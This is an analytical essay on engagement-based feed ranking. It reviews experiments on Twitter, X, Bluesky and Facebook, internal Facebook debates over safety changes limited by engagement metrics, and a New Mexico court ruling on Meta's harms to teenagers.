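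*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system for recommending newly released shows without waiting 60 days to measure how active people are. It predicts their 60-day activity from their first reactions and updates the prediction as more days pass. In an A/B test, the system increased 60-day activity per recommendation. But 60-day activity is still engagement, so a user who keeps returning out of a habit they dislike would count as a success.

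### When engagement is a good guide

Engagement data contain a lot of information about taste. Someone who watches every video about woodworking to the end and skips every video about cars probably prefers woodworking. Surveys could show this too, but they produce far less data, so a platform that ignored behaviour would know little about most of its users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible feed if none of the content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. These conditions are plausible for a woodworking channel, but less so for a feed that mixes friends' news, celebrity gossip and political rows.

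Time spent and satisfaction can also rise together. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes an A/B test on a video app in which the ranking model learned from users' answers to satisfaction surveys. Users reported more satisfaction and less dissatisfaction, and watched for longer. This is good evidence that a platform doesn't always have to sacrifice engagement to please its users. It doesn't show that optimising for engagement would make users more satisfied, because the model in the test learned from their survey answers.

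Personalisation also has measurable value. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. The case is strongest for purchases, because people tend to think before they pay. Scrolling is free, so it is weaker evidence that the user is better off.

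Recommending only what people say is good for them would not help either, because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, a worthy recommendation does nothing for a user who ignores it and opens a different app. In their model, the best recommendation balances an item's lasting value against the chance that the user will choose it over the alternatives. This favours a good video with some immediate appeal for someone who would otherwise scroll aimlessly elsewhere, but it may mean recommending nothing to a student who should be revising for an exam. They add that their results apply better to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to feeds where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same.

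The companies' best theoretical defence is the retention argument, that a product which harms its users will lose them. The two-selves model partly supports this, since users in the model stay away from an app once it makes them worse off. How well this protects them depends on what else they could be doing.

In the earlier example, with ten wanted items worth 1.5 each, suppose that users' alternatives are worth between 0.5 and 1.5 per item, spread evenly across users. Adding three unwanted items to each session then drives away about a third of users. Total time on the platform falls by 15%, so a company that tracks it for long enough will reverse the change. If instead nobody has an alternative worth more than 1 per item, the company can add five unwanted items before anyone leaves. Doing so raises total time by half and halves the average user's welfare.

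Optimising for retention protects users who have a good alternative to the platform. That protection is weaker on social networks, because users who leave lose contact with friends who stay. A rival app may be just as tempting, and habit can keep people returning after they stop benefiting.

It offers even less protection against the harm in the model by Germano and colleagues, in which promoting extreme articles increases total engagement without discouraging moderate readers from clicking. The company would see more activity and no loss of users, however long it ran the test.

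## What experiments on feeds have found

If posts draw engagement partly because they are hard to ignore, an engagement-ranked feed should contain more provocative material than an unranked one. Researchers have tested this by comparing two feeds for the same person, and by randomly assigning people to different feeds and surveying them weeks later. Ranking clearly changed what people saw, but its effects on their feelings and beliefs were harder to detect and varied between studies.

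### What people see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two Twitter feeds for each of 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in one random order.

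Tweets from the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical engagement-based tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Tweets from the engagement-based feed were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and its labels gave a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on how partisan readers interpret one another.

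The chronological feed already reflects whom people choose to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the gap. But Twitter's ranking had many ingredients, and outsiders could not vary them one at a time. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone build a feed. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this to write their own ranking systems. They enrolled 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky, and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the presidential election of November 2024:

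- The engagement-based feed favoured posts that resembled those the user had engaged with before, or that were popular across the platform.
- The chronological feed showed the newest posts, but drew them from the whole platform and not only from accounts the user followed.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement-based ranking and then reordered the political posts. It demoted toxic posts and people who had posted more than five times that day, and promoted posts that made reasoned points.

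The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Toxic posts were much rarer, making up 2.9% of posts on Bluesky and 4.3% of a simulated engagement-based feed in a pilot that the team described in its replies to the journal's referees. That is 48% more, but only 1.4 extra toxic posts in every hundred.

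Posts from outside a user's network were consistently more toxic than those from inside it. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from outside were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from inside. This difference gives some support to X's practice of applying stricter safety rules to posts from strangers.

The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one. It also showed slightly fewer constructive posts, although the team had designed it to promote them. About 10% of the posts that the software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, so the engagement-based feed tended to promote those posts too. The diversified feed also demoted people who posted heavily. They wrote more constructive posts than other people did, as well as more toxic ones, so demoting them to reduce toxicity also reduces the number of constructive posts shown.

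All of these percentages depend on classifiers. When Brady and colleagues checked theirs against human coders, the one for posts about social groups was right only 62% of the time. They relabelled every post with a new classifier that was right 80% of the time. The revised results were closer to those for the other kinds of content, and suggested that the first classifier had led them to underestimate how much the engagement-based feed amplified posts about social groups.

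Ranking also changes whose posts people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts in each of X's two feeds for several hundred American users in 2023. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied more of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one (27.3% against 21.5%), as did entertainment accounts (51.6% against 42.4%). The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and a slightly larger share of liberal posts (33.0% against 32.0%).

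An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had more mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved tens of thousands of consenting American users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 presidential election. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Facebook's algorithm seemed to be reducing people's exposure to misinformation.

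Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. According to the press report *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, one change gave more weight to secret scores that Facebook assigned to publishers for the quality of their journalism. Bagchi and colleagues found that the emergency changes reduced the misinformation in users' feeds. For part of the experiment, then, Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually strict version of the algorithm, so it is unclear how the ordinary algorithm would have compared. The finding is also good evidence that a company can reduce misinformation by changing how it ranks posts.

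A companion experiment switched off reshares for some Facebook users. They saw significantly less news from untrustworthy sources and less political news overall, as Fortune (2023) reported. This fits a finding by Facebook's own researchers that misinformation was unusually common among reshares.

### Whether people like what they see

Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet they rated, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Tweets from the engagement-based feed scored only slightly higher than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and political tweets from the engagement-based feed scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Together, these results show a gap between stated and revealed preferences on a real platform, which was widest for political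 tweets.

The engagement-based feed raised all four of the emotions the researchers measured. Anger rose the most, by 0.27 standard deviations, while happiness and anxiety each rose by 0.12 and sadness by 0.09. The researchers had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, because they thought contented users would come back. The general rise in emotion may be why people stayed longer without liking the feed much more.

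A platform could instead rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a person's roughly 20 tweets: 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, which were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based feed.

But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers thought no better of their opponents than they did after seeing the engagement-based feed. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a calmer but more one-sided feed.

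That conclusion is tentative, because the simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person and the engagement-based algorithm had picked half of them. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed contained much less hostility and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side. The effect may also be limited to politics. In an earlier Facebook study, which defined groups by race or religion, ranking by engagement instead showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer.

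A test by Facebook itself suggests that people may not prefer a plain chronological feed. In February 2018, a researcher at the company switched off ranking almost entirely for 0.05% of users, as Kantrowitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*. Engagement fell significantly, posts from groups rose to the top, and people hid 50% more posts. Hiding a post is a deliberate act, so in this case both people's behaviour and their explicit complaints counted against the unranked feed.

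Facebook still earned more money from these users. Social Media Today explained that they had to scroll further to find something relevant, and so passed more ads. The gain might not have lasted, since people who find a feed tedious may eventually stop opening it.

Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) argued that the result undercut the view, which many people had taken from Haugen's documents, that the algorithms were dangerous. The result counts against her proposal to make platforms abandon engagement-based ranking, if the replacement is no ranking. It is much weaker evidence against ranking by some other measure, such as whether people find a post worthwhile. Facebook's users had also joined groups and followed pages while an algorithm was filtering the posts they saw. Given time, many would probably have unfollowed the noisiest ones.

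On Bluesky, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying the platform more after the election than people with the engagement-based feed, and the three groups logged in about equally often. So the team reduced toxic content without any visible loss of users. But participants had to agree to log in regularly to join the study, so it is a poor test of whether people would have stopped using the platform.

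### What people believe

Guess and colleagues found that three months with a chronological feed had no significant effect on political attitudes, including how much people disliked the other party. Switching off reshares had no significant effect on attitudes either.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that claims in public debate go well beyond what such evidence supports. They identify three common misperceptions: that the average user sees a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. The 2020 results support their scepticism about quick effects on the average American. However, the results provide little evidence about the effects of using a ranked feed for years, because the participants had already done so when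 the experiment began.

Gauthier and colleagues addressed this directly in an experiment on X, where users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks between July and September. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic one. The table shows how those who switched differed from those who stayed, in percentage points.

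| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Switching on the algorithm moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. If the algorithm had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 250 experiments. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change in either experiment.

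The accounts that people followed may explain the asymmetry. Users who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People still follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off. If something similar happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment removed the ranking but left much of the effect of years of ranking in place.

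This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for these traits did not remove the asymmetry, but people who seek out a different setting may also differ in unrecorded ways, such as wanting more control.

The experiment shows that seven weeks of a ranked feed can shift some people's opinions on current events. It does not show that optimising for engagement generally favours conservatives. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm was already favouring right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

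On Bluesky, Brady and colleagues looked mainly at what people believed about each other. Users with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. Other results surprised the team. Before the election, these users gave lower estimates of how much of Bluesky's content was toxic, by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, although their own feeds contained more of it. They also thought that other people were less tolerant of toxic posts, by about 5 points. (In Northwestern University's summary, Brady describes this last error the other way round, but the paper's supplementary tables show lower perceived tolerance.)

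Participants' own political positions hardly changed. On six issues, including abortion and gun control, the average extremity of their views differed between the engagement-based and chronological groups by less than half a point out of 100, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. This is good evidence against a large effect within eight weeks.

The finding that feeds did not change what people liked, shared or posted is much less informative. The team calculated that, for most kinds of content, its data could rule out only falls of more than about 50% to 70% and rises of more than about 100% to 175%. The engagement-based feed could have doubled the chance that someone engaged with a moralising post without the experiment detecting it. In an earlier experiment, hiding toxic posts did reduce users' engagement with toxic content.

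### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from asking people different things at different times. Milli and colleagues asked how each tweet made the reader feel about their political opponents, and tweets from the engagement-based feed made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about them. In the 2020 studies, researchers asked about opponents in general, weeks or months into the experiment. A tweet can make someone angry without changing their opinion of the other party months later. Views on a current news story, such as the investigations of Trump, are probably easier to change than party loyalties that people have held since their youth. Those loyalties can still shift, since researchers changed how users felt about the other party by moving hostile political posts up or down within X's feed.

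The studies also compared different feeds. Twitter's chronological feed contained accounts the user had chosen, so the Twitter study measured what ranking added to those choices. The Bluesky team sampled posts from strangers across the platform, which meant their study measured what ranking selected from the platform as a whole. The ranked feeds differed too. Facebook's included measures against misinformation, while Brady and colleagues built theirs to imitate commercial ranking but first filtered hate speech, spam and sexual content out of all three feeds. Their engagement-based feed was probably milder than one on a platform that lets more of this material through.

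The jump from 37% to nearly 80% on Bluesky suggests that timing matters even within one experiment. The election increased the number of political posts, so the engagement-based feed had more of them to promote. Bluesky was also growing very fast, and people who joined after the start of September 2024 expressed more outrage in their posts than earlier members. A study in a quieter month might have found a much smaller effect.

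Many of the studies are too small to detect the effects they look for. A referee warned Brady and colleagues that feeds usually change attitudes by much less than 0.10 standard deviations, the smallest effect their original plan could detect. The referee cited an experiment with 17,635 participants that found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 on dislike of the other party. Detecting an effect one third as large takes about nine times as many people. The team responded by making perceived hostility a main outcome instead of people's own hostility.

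Participants also drop out. Of the 2,000 people who enrolled in the Bluesky study, 1,834 opened the assigned feed and 1,475 met the participation requirement. To keep that many, the team relaxed the requirement, with the editor's approval, from taking part in 75% of the eight weeks to taking part in five of them. The conclusions held under stricter and looser requirements, so this is a minor weakness.

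More seriously, no experiment that changes the feeds of a small number of people can measure how ranking changes what others post. If a political party reacts to engagement-based ranking by posting more attacks, followers with chronological feeds and followers with ranked feeds will both see them. The experiment will record no difference between the two groups, although ranking has made both groups' feeds more negative. To measure that effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole country or platform and compare it with another.

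### Beyond American users and English posts

The studies of Twitter, X, Bluesky and the 2020 election all recruited participants in the United States and relied heavily on American political categories, such as party or support for Trump. Some samples were unrepresentative even of American users. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%.

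In September 2024, shortly before the Bluesky study began, a ban on X in Brazil brought a wave of Brazilians to Bluesky. The researchers' software discarded every post that was not in English before ranking anything, because their word lists for moral and emotional language were in English. Researchers depend on the same kind of tools as moderators, so they know least about feeds in the languages where those tools are weakest.

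In a test lasting several months, Facebook split the feed in two in a handful of countries, including Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala and Serbia. One feed showed posts from friends and family, and the other showed posts from companies, celebrities and media outlets. Facebook ended the test in March 2018 because of users' feedback, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*. The test concerned where publishers' posts should appear, so it does not show how ranking affects hostility or beliefs.

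Independent researchers have run large experiments in Africa, but on other questions. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) tested 40 combinations of measures intended to make Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria more discerning about what they shared. The researchers contacted people through Messenger, Facebook's chat service, and did not change the feed.

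There are good reasons to doubt that the American findings apply elsewhere. A ranking system can only promote posts that moderation has left up. Where classifiers miss more hate speech, an engagement-based feed has more of it to spread, and the difference between that feed and a chronological one could be much larger than in the United States. Researchers may also need to look for a different harm. Small average changes in how Americans feel about the other party are very weak evidence about whether a feed can help a few violent people organise an attack on a minority.

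## How safety changes are tested and turned down inside a company

Outside researchers can build a calmer feed and test it on volunteers, but only the company can give it to all its users. Employees who want to launch a safety change must get it through the same tests and reviews as other product changes, and sometimes extra ones. Most of what outsiders know about this process concerns Facebook and Instagram between 2016 and 2023.

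### From proposal to launch review

A safety change usually starts with a team whose job is to reduce a particular harm. The industry calls this integrity work. The team chooses a measure of success, often prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to harmful posts. It then runs an A/B test on a small share of users.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, describes a test of three ranking changes. A team working on societal violence wanted to know which would best reduce inflammatory posts during a crisis. It planned to try them for a month on 3% of users in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, with another 1% as a control group. The team would measure inflammatory posts and misinformation, as well as "core growth metrics", including Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) and sessions, the number of times people open the app.

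Companies often use growth measures as guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. These limits help rule out changes that would make the app useless, such as a filter that eliminates hate speech by hiding every post. But they can also block a change that works. Suppose the limit for sessions is a fall of 0.2%, and a change cuts views of hateful posts by 15% but sessions by 0.3%. The change fails the review even though it achieved the team's goal. The team can weaken
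 it until it passes, restrict it to a few topics, or ask an executive for an exception.

Any loss of engagement from a safety change is also easier to measure than the benefit. Almost every user produces engagement data, so a large test can detect a fall of a fraction of 1%. Serious abuse is rare and many victims never report it, so estimates of the benefit are much less precise. According to New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023), an overview of the leaked documents, employees complained that the company favoured problems it could quantify and rewarded people who fixed spectacular failures more than people who prevented them.

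Some ideas stall before anyone formally rejects them. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a test in which a researcher stopped videos in the feed from playing automatically, hoping that people would post more. The researcher thought this might be good for users' wellbeing. But MSI fell and people had fewer long sessions, so the researcher concluded that a wide launch would be difficult.

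### Policy staff and Sparing Sharing

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that every significant integrity change to ranking at Facebook, even one that had tested well, needed approval from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees nicknamed the process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments could not agree, the decision went to Zuckerberg.

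In 2017 the integrity team for the feed proposed a change called Sparing Sharing, which would have reduced the spread of posts that the most active accounts disproportionately favoured. A user who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than one who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. The change was a direct remedy for the problem in the model by Germano and colleagues, where a vocal minority determines what moderates see.

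Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other executives objected. People who heard him said he gave the example of a Girl Scout troop that would unfairly lose its audience because it shared heavily to promote its cookies. Kaplan later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. According to people briefed on the meeting, Zuckerberg heard both sides and told the team to go ahead, but with the weighting cut by 80%. If the effect was proportional, a post that would have lost half its reach under the full version would have lost about 10% under this one.

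The team's leader, Carlos Gomez Uribe, left within the year. He told Horwitz and Seetharaman that executives had focused too narrowly on how integrity changes would affect American politics. His proposal would have affected conservatives most in the United States, but he said that the opposite was true in other countries, where users also got the weaker version.

Policy staff also stopped changes outright. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook memo written by a departing researcher in December 2020, describes a veto of several changes to group recommendations that July. The stated reason was that political groups would notice their reach falling and accuse Facebook of bias during the election. Cameron and colleagues cite an employee's August 2019 post about an update to favour high-quality news, which the company dropped to avoid accusations of anti-conservative bias.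 Facebook had earlier said it did not withhold any feed changes because of their potential impact on one political party, and it declined to comment on the discrepancy.

There are reasonable arguments for this kind of review. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set it up, said that engineers might let their own politics influence the platform. Kaplan said he wanted to bring discipline to the process and check for unintended consequences. Facebook said internally that policy staff contribute translation, political context and knowledge of regulation, which an engineer in California may lack.

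However, the same department was responsible for writing Facebook's rules and keeping governments happy. Facebook's December 2020 memo quotes Alex Stamos, the company's former chief security officer, who wrote that outside the United States, local policy heads generally came from the ruling party and rarely from disadvantaged ethnic groups, religions or castes. If Stamos was right, the person explaining a minority's situation to the reviewers may have had a reason to protect the politicians attacking that minority.

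### The attempt to remove downstream MSI

In April 2019 a data scientist at Facebook proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Other data scientists then focused on downstream MSI, the points a post gained from expected reactions further along a chain of reshares. After tests showed that weakening this factor reduced false content, Facebook made the change for civic and health posts in spring 2020.

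The integrity team wanted to extend the change to all topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented this and other proposals to Zuckerberg, then wrote to colleagues in April 2020 about his response. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote in a note that Hagey and Horwitz quote. He was open to testing, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company was already making similar changes for a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

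MSI was therefore a constraint on safety changes as well as a goal. The note is good evidence that Zuckerberg knew the proposal's purpose and made its launch conditional on engagement. It is weaker evidence of how much safety he gave up, because neither the size of a "material" loss nor the expected fall in MSI is public. In an interview for CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*, former Facebook executive Brian Boland called the note "a perfect, straightforward example" of growth conflicting with safety.

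Facebook had reasons to protect MSI. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the app. Tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, although many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse. In a memo defending itself, Facebook wrote that the 2018 change was "heavily driven by internal and external research" on the value of engaging with friends and family. Both motives could be genuine, but only the fear of losing users explains why MSI had to stay high after researchers had linked part of it to misinformation.

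Facebook staff called some measures of this kind "soft actions". The term appears to mean measures short of removal, such as demotion. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists several internal documents with the term in their titles, including a discussion of Zuckerberg's feedback. In 2019, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would remove posts that broke specific rules and otherwise interfere as little as possible. That left soft actions as the main tool against harmful posts that broke no rule, and the condition about MSI limited how strong those actions could be.

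Limiting the change to civic and health posts also made it depend on a classifier to recognise them. In the earlier example, the street-fight post from the neighbourhood group scored 5.25 with downstream MSI and 2.25 without it, while the playground post scored 1.15. If the classifier labels the street-fight post as civic, the post loses its downstream points, and a further cut of about 50% ranks it below the playground post. If the classifier misses it, the platform has to cut its score by more than 78% to get the same result. The team behind Facebook's crisis experiment proposed removing the downstream term for every post because, they wrote, the civic classifier did not have high coverage in many at-risk countries.

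Some opposition came from an employee who wanted stronger demotions. The author of the memo on political influence also wrote a critique of "de-amplification", the internal name for penalising downstream engagement. He described a post's score as

score = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

where "upstream" is the engagement expected from the viewer and "downstream" is the engagement expected from people further along. An ordinary demotion reduces γ₁, which lowers the whole score, while de-amplification reduces γ₂, which lowers only the downstream part. He made three main objections:

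- If two posts are equally harmful and draw equal engagement, it makes no sense to penalise only the one whose engagement comes from reshares. For the same loss of engagement, the company could remove more harm by demoting posts according to how harmful they are.
- The downstream prediction should already be lower for a post that the system will demote in other people's feeds, so an extra penalty may count the same problem twice.
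- He believed that Facebook still gave full credit for downstream engagement when it evaluated experiments. An engineer who found another way to promote the same clickbait would therefore get good test results and launch it, which would undo the safety change.

A colleague replied that Facebook's detection of misinformation was often "awful", so the company could not simply demote more of it. The choice depends largely on how accurate the classifiers are. Demoting misinformation directly is better if they are accurate, but where they barely work, a penalty that ignores what a post says may be the only one available, even though it also reduces the reach of harmless posts. The objection about experiments applies in either case, because a safety rule in the ranking formula will not last if teams can gain credit by working around it.

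In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's note, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### How much a leaked document can prove

Facebook called Haugen's collection a "curated selection" that misrepresented its work, and told CBS News that it had invested $13 billion in keeping people safe. Neither statement addresses a specific document. But there are good reasons to be cautious about what a leaked post can prove, and people who did the work have given some of them.

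In *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity employee told the newsletter Platformer that most of the Facebook Papers were posts and comment threads from Workplace, Facebook's internal social network. Anyone could post about anything, and many people who joined a debate had no part in the decision. Because the published copies hide names and job titles, readers often cannot tell an expert from an employee who was procrastinating.

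Stepanov's note is stronger evidence than most of these posts, because she presented the proposals herself and was telling colleagues what had been decided. It is still one person's summary of a conversation. The critique of de-amplification is a clear account of an argument, but its author wrote that he had not followed the project closely, so his claims about how Facebook evaluated experiments are less reliable than his reasoning.

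A dated research report can show that employees had found a problem by a particular time. Outsiders cannot work out from a collection of rejected proposals what share Facebook turned down, because they don't know how many it approved. A single memo also cannot establish all of an executive's reasons for a decision or rule out a later fix.

### What the New Mexico court found

Court cases test internal documents better, because the company can question witnesses and produce its own evidence, though each side still chooses which documents to present. In August 2026 New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled, after two trials, that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harmed teenagers.

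The evidence included an internal presentation from May 2020 with a diagram whose arrows led from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent". Anyone who proposed sending teenagers fewer notifications could therefore expect the guardrails on sessions and time spent to count against the idea. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called low-value notifications, autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like".

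In August 2022 Meta's researchers reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. They also found that 7.4% used it late at night, when it was probably replacing sleep. An engagement metric counts those late-night sessions as a gain. About 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico used Instagram each month in early 2024, so a similar rate of late-night use there would mean up to 14,000 teenagers.

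Another presentation, from June 2023, stated that teenagers "have worse integrity experiences than adults" and that their ranking was "especially driven by engagement terms". This shows that Meta's researchers knew the company was relying heavily on engagement for the group they had found to be less safe. It does not prove that the ranking caused the worse experiences, since teenagers also differ from adults in whom they meet online and what they look for.

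Account recommendations caused a more serious harm. The New Mexico court found that Meta's system recommended more children's accounts to adults who engaged with such accounts, and recommended those adults to children. In June 2019, an internal study found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers, adults who befriend children to abuse them, were teenagers. An employee wrote in an October 2020 chat that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

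The 26% has no comparison figure for ordinary adults, so it is unclear whether groomers were recommended more teenagers than other users were. The 80% comes from a chat message that does not give the total number of connections. Even so, a system that recommended any teenagers to people the company had identified as groomers had failed at a basic safety task, and a metric based on new connections would have counted each connection between a groomer and a teenager as a success.

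Narayanan, the algorithm expert, testified that Meta could measure value over the long run instead of relying on very short experiments. It could also ask users more often what they value, and build safety and wellbeing into the goals that the algorithm optimises. The data that help the algorithm predict engagement could also help it meet these goals. Longer experiments matter most for harms that accumulate. For example, a teenager who sleeps slightly less each week may look like a satisfied user in a two-week experiment.

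Meta called three experts who testified that studies have not definitively shown that social media harms mental health. The judge considered their approach too restrictive and gave more weight to witnesses who had looked at the evidence as a whole. He accepted that poverty, violence and other factors also affect young people in New Mexico, and that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case. He also found that Meta's services have real value, including as a source of news and education and a way for small businesses to reach customers.

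### How an average can hide a minority

Even a company that measures harm carefully can miss it by averaging over all users. Suppose a platform tests a new ranking on 1 million people and compares them with a control group of the same size. Engagement rises by 1%, but reports of abuse double among speakers of one language, who make up 2% of users. With an invented rate of one report per 1,000 people each week, the numbers are:

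| Users | Number in each group | Weekly reports, old ranking | Weekly reports, new ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the minority language | 20,000 | 20 | 40 | +100% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 980 | 980 | 0% |
| **All users** | **1,000,000** | **1,000** | **1,020** | **+2%** |

If the launch metric is engagement, the reviewers see only the 1% gain. Adding a guardrail on total reports would not necessarily help. Two groups of this size would differ by more than 20 reports more than half the time by chance alone, and a guardrail that allowed a 5% rise would not block the change. The total would reach that limit only if reports in the minority language rose to 70, three and a half times the old number. If the platform has 3 billion users, launching the change would lead to an extra 60,000 reports a week from 60 million people.

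A rise in overall engagement could hide a loss in the same way. If speakers of the minority language used the app 10% less, a rise of just over 1.2% among everyone else would still produce an overall gain of 1%.

The company could check each language separately, but small groups give unreliable results. If reports arrive independently, chance would produce a jump from 20 to 40 reports in a given group about once in 150 tests. A team that checked 50 groups of this size in each test would see at least one such false alarm in more than a quarter of its tests. Including ten times as many speakers of the language would help, because a rise from 200 to 400 would leave little doubt, but it would also expose more of them to a harmful change. If speakers rarely report abuse, perhaps because nobody answers in their language, even a doubling may be too small to notice.

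Project Daisy, Meta's plan to hide like counts, is a documented case in which average results outweighed benefits to a minority of users. In the tests, people could see like counts on their own posts but not on other people's. This made teenagers on both Instagram and Facebook care less about likes, and some reported good effects on themselves and others, but the researchers did not think the findings made a strong case for launching. Some users also missed the counts, which had helped them find popular posts.

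Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced revenue by an estimated 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Staff had planned to launch the change in March 2020 but then considered blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. Instagram launched it in May 2021 as an option that users had to switch on, explaining that some people benefited from hiding the counts and others found it annoying. This would mostly benefit people who knew about the setting and chose to use it. In 2026 the New Mexico court ordered Meta to hide the counts by default for users under 18.

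Facebook ran its test in Australia, and the researchers recommended against launching at all. Their reason was that likes were not a top concern for people on Facebook. That was true of the average user, but only about 5% of users were teenagers, so even a clear benefit to them would barely have changed the overall result. The estimated 0.23% fall in revenue was not the obstacle, since its margin of error was ten times as large.

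## How the value of a market shapes its protection

A launch review that averages over all users gives little weight to a small group. A review of costs can also give little weight to a populous country if its users bring in little money.

Moderation helps a platform keep users and advertisers who dislike abuse, but it costs money and removes posts that hold people's attention, and sometimes the people who wrote them. A company that cares only about profit will moderate where the gain exceeds the loss.

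### When removing posts pays

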